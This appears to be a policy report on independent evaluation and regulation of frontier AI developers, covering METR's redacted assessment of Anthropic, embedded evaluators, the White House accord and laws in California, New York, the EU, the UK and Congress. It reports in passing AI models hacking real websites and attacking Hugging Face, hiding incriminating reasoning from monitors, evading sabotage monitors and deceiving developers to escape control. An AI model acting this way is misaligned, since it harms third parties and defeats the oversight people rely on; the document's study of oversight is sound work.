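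The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. With other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

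Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, and all of these figures except the last span it, so a reader with only the public numbers can't tell whether the company had crossed the threshold. METR had evidence beyond the index. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

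METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa reports that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

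Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help less careful developers and might raise the risk under review. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. An earlier METR pilot shows that inside access does not always end this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may be more open about possible misbehaviour by their agents than about what makes their research fast.

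Inside access still revealed a doubt that the public could not have learned about otherwise. The public version of the August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that it seemed plausible that the overall factor did exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. The public version left this out, and with an estimate so close to 2, a small difference decides whether the threshold applies.

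More people could check the redacted evidence without it being published. Anthropic could show the same data to a second evaluator, who would publish an estimate before seeing METR's. The government could also get access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. The same post quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the published assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's own announcement came five days after METR's report.

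### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) counts six evaluators and reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, and the consultancy Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July.

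Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and ask staff why they made a decision, so they may notice a problem before release. A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what its authors chose to include. Embedded evaluators can also answer both of the questions above, since Anthropic wants them to assess its models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. When the company searched its records in July and found the three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites, it overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude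 review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if nobody had asked for the files.

The same episode shows that outsiders can add risk. All four incidents happened in hacking tests that one outside partner had built, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Each additional organisation with access to powerful models or their test environments can make a similar mistake.

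OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. METR had already tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents and investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Four groups using different methods are less likely to miss a problem than one group working alone. For example, if a model has learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, Goodfire's methods might detect what a reader of the transcripts would miss.

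Arrangements like this one depend on how the parties handle conflicts of interest, disagreements and publication. Conflicts can arise unexpectedly, as when Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and gained a financial interest in one of its competitor OpenAI's assessors. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare their safeguards but must keep each company's secrets from the other.

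Most disputes will probably be about what assessors may publish. Suppose an assessor finds that OpenAI's monitors miss one in ten sabotage attempts, and OpenAI objects that publishing the figure would encourage attackers. If the company makes the final decision, the public may read only that monitoring "could improve". Under the terms METR had at Anthropic in November, the assessor could at least add that the company had removed a fact important to the conclusion. A better rule would let a third party, agreed on by both sides, decide quickly whether publishing the figure would be dangerous or only embarrass the company.

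### How independent the evaluators are

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who work in the same building.

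SE Gyges also points to METR's financial ties to AI companies and their investors. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It also recently received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. These ties would make it hard for METR to meet the standard of independence that applies to financial auditors, though they don't show that anyone influenced a finding.

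METR's record is some evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" and wrote that the July models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they had not, which a reviewer trying to please the company would be unlikely to do. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November, each time while faulting the evidence or doubting part of the assessment, and a captured reviewer might do the same. Outsiders could more easily judge METR's independence if a second group without these ties reviewed one of the same reports.

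METR has a small staff and limited authority over Anthropic. SE Gyges gives METR's staff as about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the November team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has real influence over a company that markets itself on safety because it can publish unwelcome findings, but it cannot order anyone to fix the problems it finds.

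Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but Anthropic pays it. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt its other business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If all developers paid into a fund and an outside body spent it, the evaluated company could not choose or dismiss its evaluator.

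### The White House accord and its deadlines

Outside assessment became a promise of the wider industry on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, are not among the six. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In outline, each company agreed

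- to adopt strong internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to give internal staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not;
- to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work;
- to have an independent committee of the board review reports on progress.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

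| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

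The accord's dates make it easier to check than the Seoul text, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work, so companies that have done less should have the most work to do to meet the auditor deadline. But the pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for completing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later.

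Companies hire the auditor a month before their minimum standards for controls are due, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to audit against. It could use the month to plan, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own work. Because each company sets its own standards, one with modest controls could also get a clean report while a stricter company got a critical one.

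### What would count as an adequate audit

In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves open who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' own work. Reports should also state what the assessor left out, so that customers do not mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement.

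Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if accreditation became the norm. That is a reason to be wary of the remedy, since accreditation could shut out small specialist groups such as METR. But others support the diagnosis. Anthropic, which is paying for an evaluation, says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds similar doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

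A standard for checking whether procedures were followed could come fairly soon. Auditors of finance and cybersecurity have decades of practice in sampling records, testing controls and documenting exceptions, and much of that applies to questions such as whether alerts reached the right person in time. No comparable practice exists for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, and an official standard for that written now might lock in tests that models will soon pass or learn to recognise.

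When auditors assess claims about risk, it would be more useful to standardise the conditions they work under than their methods. An auditor could have a guaranteed minimum of access, a right to publish, and a duty to state how confident it is and which evidence it could not disclose. The company would have to answer each serious finding by a set date. METR's November assessment already meets several of these conditions, but they would not fix its weakest point, the redacted evidence. Somebody with a legal right to the full record would have to check whether the redactions were justified.

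## Laws that build on the voluntary commitments

A legislature can give officials the right to see a company's full safety record and can penalise broken promises. The laws and proposals so far differ mainly in who decides how much protection a model needs. California and New York require large developers to write and follow a safety framework, but let them choose the level of protection. In the EU, a developer also proposes its own level but has to justify it to a regulator. Under several proposals in Washington and London, the government would set the level.

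Most of these laws have similar requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in US state bills and in international approaches: a safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. The Seoul signatories promised all four in 2024.

### California's SB 53

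California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act's central requirement is that large developers write, publish and comply with a framework for their frontier models and review it at least once a year. This requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

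The framework has to explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds, chooses mitigations based on its assessments, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set an acceptable likelihood for such an incident or specify which safeguards a given capability requires, and no official can order a developer to lower its thresholds.

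SB 53 goes further than the Seoul commitments in several ways. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about its compliance. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

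California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is a vague risk tolerance, but a court, rather than the company, would have applied it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. SB 53's drafters also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General update key definitions, and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature.

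The law is weakest at checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Attorney General's November suit over OpenAI's internal policies may show how far a court will hold a developer to its own documents.

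### New York's RAISE Act

New York made a similar retreat. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law.

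| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
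| Who can add detail | Mainly the Legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amendment cut the penalties sharply. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's new office may matter more than the fines because it can make rules, a power described in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If its powers extend that far, the office could require every framework to state a measurable trigger for each safeguard. California would probably need a new statute to do this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this type.

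### The first year in California

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group produced after Newsom's veto. Companies know most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a study of how this approach is working. The study calls the law a critical first step.

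Their findings suggest that California has made more progress on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Ten months after the law took effect, they still consider it unsettled which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They worry too about AI that fully automates AI research, which they say will require a new response from the state.

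The statute's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, an escaped model counts only if it deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's servers, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, might therefore fall outside the duty to report, although a regulator would want to study such a near miss.

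Since the study was written, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. They know the subject from the inside, but the study concerns all three organisations, which is a reason to treat its generally favourable view of the law with some caution.

### The EU's Code of Practice

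The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law because it requires providers to reduce risk as well as keep their promises. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable.

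The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both are still bound by the duties in Article 55.

| Subject | Required by the AI Act | Added by the Code for signatories |
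|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and assess systemic risks | Always cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation; normally use outside evaluators |
| Acceptable risk | No definition | Define measurable risk tiers or other criteria, and justify them |
| Errors in the assessment | No specific rule | Apply a safety margin |
| Mitigation | Mitigate systemic risks | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
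| Security | Adequate cybersecurity | State which attackers the security should stop |
| Incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Commitment 4 of the Code comes closest to making proportionate mitigation a rule. Under Measure 4.1, a company sets tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the current model hasn't reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, it can use other criteria.

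The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that attackers defeat the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve more than 60 of 100 weapons-related tasks. If users of earlier models typically got them to solve about 10 more tasks than the company's testers had, the company should strengthen the safeguards when its testers reach 50. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but a company in this situation would have trouble defending a decision to have no margin.

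If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to act before it goes ahead with development, release or use. The signatory can add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and must then reassess the risk. The Seoul signatories made almost the same promise in Commitment IV. Unlike them, signatories of the Code give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the office can dispute the reasoning.

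The Code also adopts the Act's principle that the scrutiny and documentation of a risk should be in proportion to it. Companies can run lighter tests between full assessments, and can phase in security as a model becomes more capable during training. A model similar to one already shown to be safe may not need outside evaluators. Signatories also need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, an exemption that resembles Google DeepMind's argument about rivals. This saves companies from spending money to protect a model that nobody would have reason to steal, but "less capable" could be hard to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

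The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict or recall a model. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with about $1 million per violation in California. The EU lets providers first decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can overrule a provider that sets the level too high.

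### Separate documents for the law

Companies have responded by writing documents for regulators. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. It covers risk assessment and mitigation, model reports, security, incident response, outside expertise and updates. It applies the "relevant parts" of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to specific obligations. OpenAI says the older framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

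The split makes sense because regulators want answers to a fixed list of questions, while engineers need a procedure they can change quickly. It also lets a company separate the promises it expects a regulator to enforce from those it makes voluntarily. The company could then drop some of the voluntary promises without any legal consequence.

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments vague. In a hypothetical case, one company promises 500 hours of outside testing before each release and does 450, while another promises "appropriate" outside testing and does 50. The Attorney General would have a simple case against the first company and hardly any against the second, although the first did nine times as much testing, so the first company's lawyers would probably advise it to remove the number from its commitment.

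The evidence on how strong this effect is in practice is thin and points both ways. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened important clauses in August and September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, though both companies could already expect the law and the EU Code had already been published. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Karnofsky defended the change by citing competition and the difficulty of stopping state-backed thieves. Legal risk may have played some part in these decisions, but nobody has shown that it did.

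The documents that companies wrote to comply with the law are in some respects broader than their voluntary ones. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks in the EU Code, but its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either. Anthropic's compliance document covers disasters with more than 50 deaths, whereas its voluntary policy is about far larger ones. The law seems to have widened the range of dangers that companies have to consider without requiring them to say precisely how they will respond.

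California could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying a minimum level of detail, so that deleting a number from the compliance document would be a violation. The EU Code already does some of this by requiring measurable tiers. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may also apply outside the compliance document, since it covers what a company says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk. The courts would have to decide whether the ban covers a promise in a separate voluntary policy that the company later ignored.

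### Proposals for a scale set by government

Some critics think companies should not choose the level of protection. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in a letter to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories include the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which grade or test these companies.

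The most direct proposal for proportionate mitigation is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the US document from November with a common scale of AI hazards. Its subtitle is "The more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards". The scale's levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test them against real incidents. The document is unsigned, so it is unclear who would sponsor it or how much support it has.

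Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match each model's risk. They would not need the company's permission to see the evidence, which would close the gap left by METR's redacted assessment. The document limits them to national security, so they would have no say over content or business decisions. For AI in military and intelligence work, it adds documented risk assessments, independent tests before use, and liability for contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks.

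Nuclear facilities are easier to classify than AI models. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure, and how far the harm from a release could spread. An AI examiner would have to rely on capability tests that models may soon saturate or recognise, so two examiners could put the same model at different levels. A public scale would still improve on a dozen private ones, since a model would no longer be "critical" at one company and "high" at another. Developers could also stop citing laxer American rivals, though they might still cite foreign ones.

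### The House of Commons committee

Britain helped launch the Seoul commitments but has no law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards those risks require, "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers and industry.

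The order makes sense because most of the other gaps the committee wants to fill depend on this one. Those gaps are in independent verification, evidence of safety before release, controls on internal use and the power to halt deployment. For example, an official with the power to halt a model's deployment needs to know how much risk is too much, or the decision will look arbitrary and the company will challenge it.

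The committee is particularly clear about the limits of the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator and tests models because companies let it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access before release, that it will be told about incidents, or that a company will act when the two disagree in their assessments. If the institute's testers found a way around a model's biological safeguards the day before launch and the developer disagreed about the danger, the developer's view would prevail.

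The committee recognises that a British threshold would have limited reach, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could control the sale of these models in Britain, but not their training abroad. The committee's recommendations, which do not bind the government, therefore combine domestic measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, with a call for evidence on a global convention. It wants Britain to pursue the convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

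### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. As of 4 December 2026, there were three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

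- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

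The bills would give the government the final say over release, which the California and New York laws do not. They differ on whether the government would also write the standards beforehand. Without a published standard, a licensing authority could still refuse a dangerous model, but developers would have to guess its requirements, and a lenient official could approve almost anything. The Trump administration already runs an informal testing arrangement with this problem. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published the framework behind it.

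Opinion in Congress has shifted quickly. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, aimed partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would revive the kind of outcome standard California and New York had dropped. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles that include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

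The companies favour something closer to the existing state laws. OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, urges Congress to adopt the elements common to the California, New York and Illinois statutes, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

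### The case for keeping commitments voluntary

The best argument against writing these promises into law is that nobody yet knows which of them work. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer looked rigorous in 2023, but the company dropped it after 13 months because no one could verify it. If a statute had required the buffer, developers might still be filing documents to show they met it. New York's law will take effect about 19 months after the legislature first passed it, while OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it under new safeguards in 27 days. Singer and colleagues accept part of this argument, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but they add that delay can leave society exposed.

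Voluntary promises can also go beyond what legislators would agree on. No US statute required OpenAI to halt its largest training run in August. A company that expects every admission to appear in a lawsuit will publish less, and few companies facing heavy penalties would have volunteered that their new model could sometimes carry out sabotage without its monitors detecting it. The Seoul commitments also cover developers in China and the United Arab Emirates, whom California and EU laws cannot fully reach.

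Even some sceptics of regulation now want a statute. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it replaces the state laws with a single set of rules. Londono objects to a costly patchwork of laws, not to binding rules as such.

Uncertainty is a strong reason not to write the design of a filter or the choice of a test into law. It does not justify letting companies publish no framework, decide alone who may see the evidence, or set the public's risk tolerance. A legislature could set that tolerance, require disclosure and inspection, protect honest reporting of bad results, and let a regulator update the technical details every few months. The risk is that the regulator would lack the staff to keep up and would end up officially approving the companies' own judgements.
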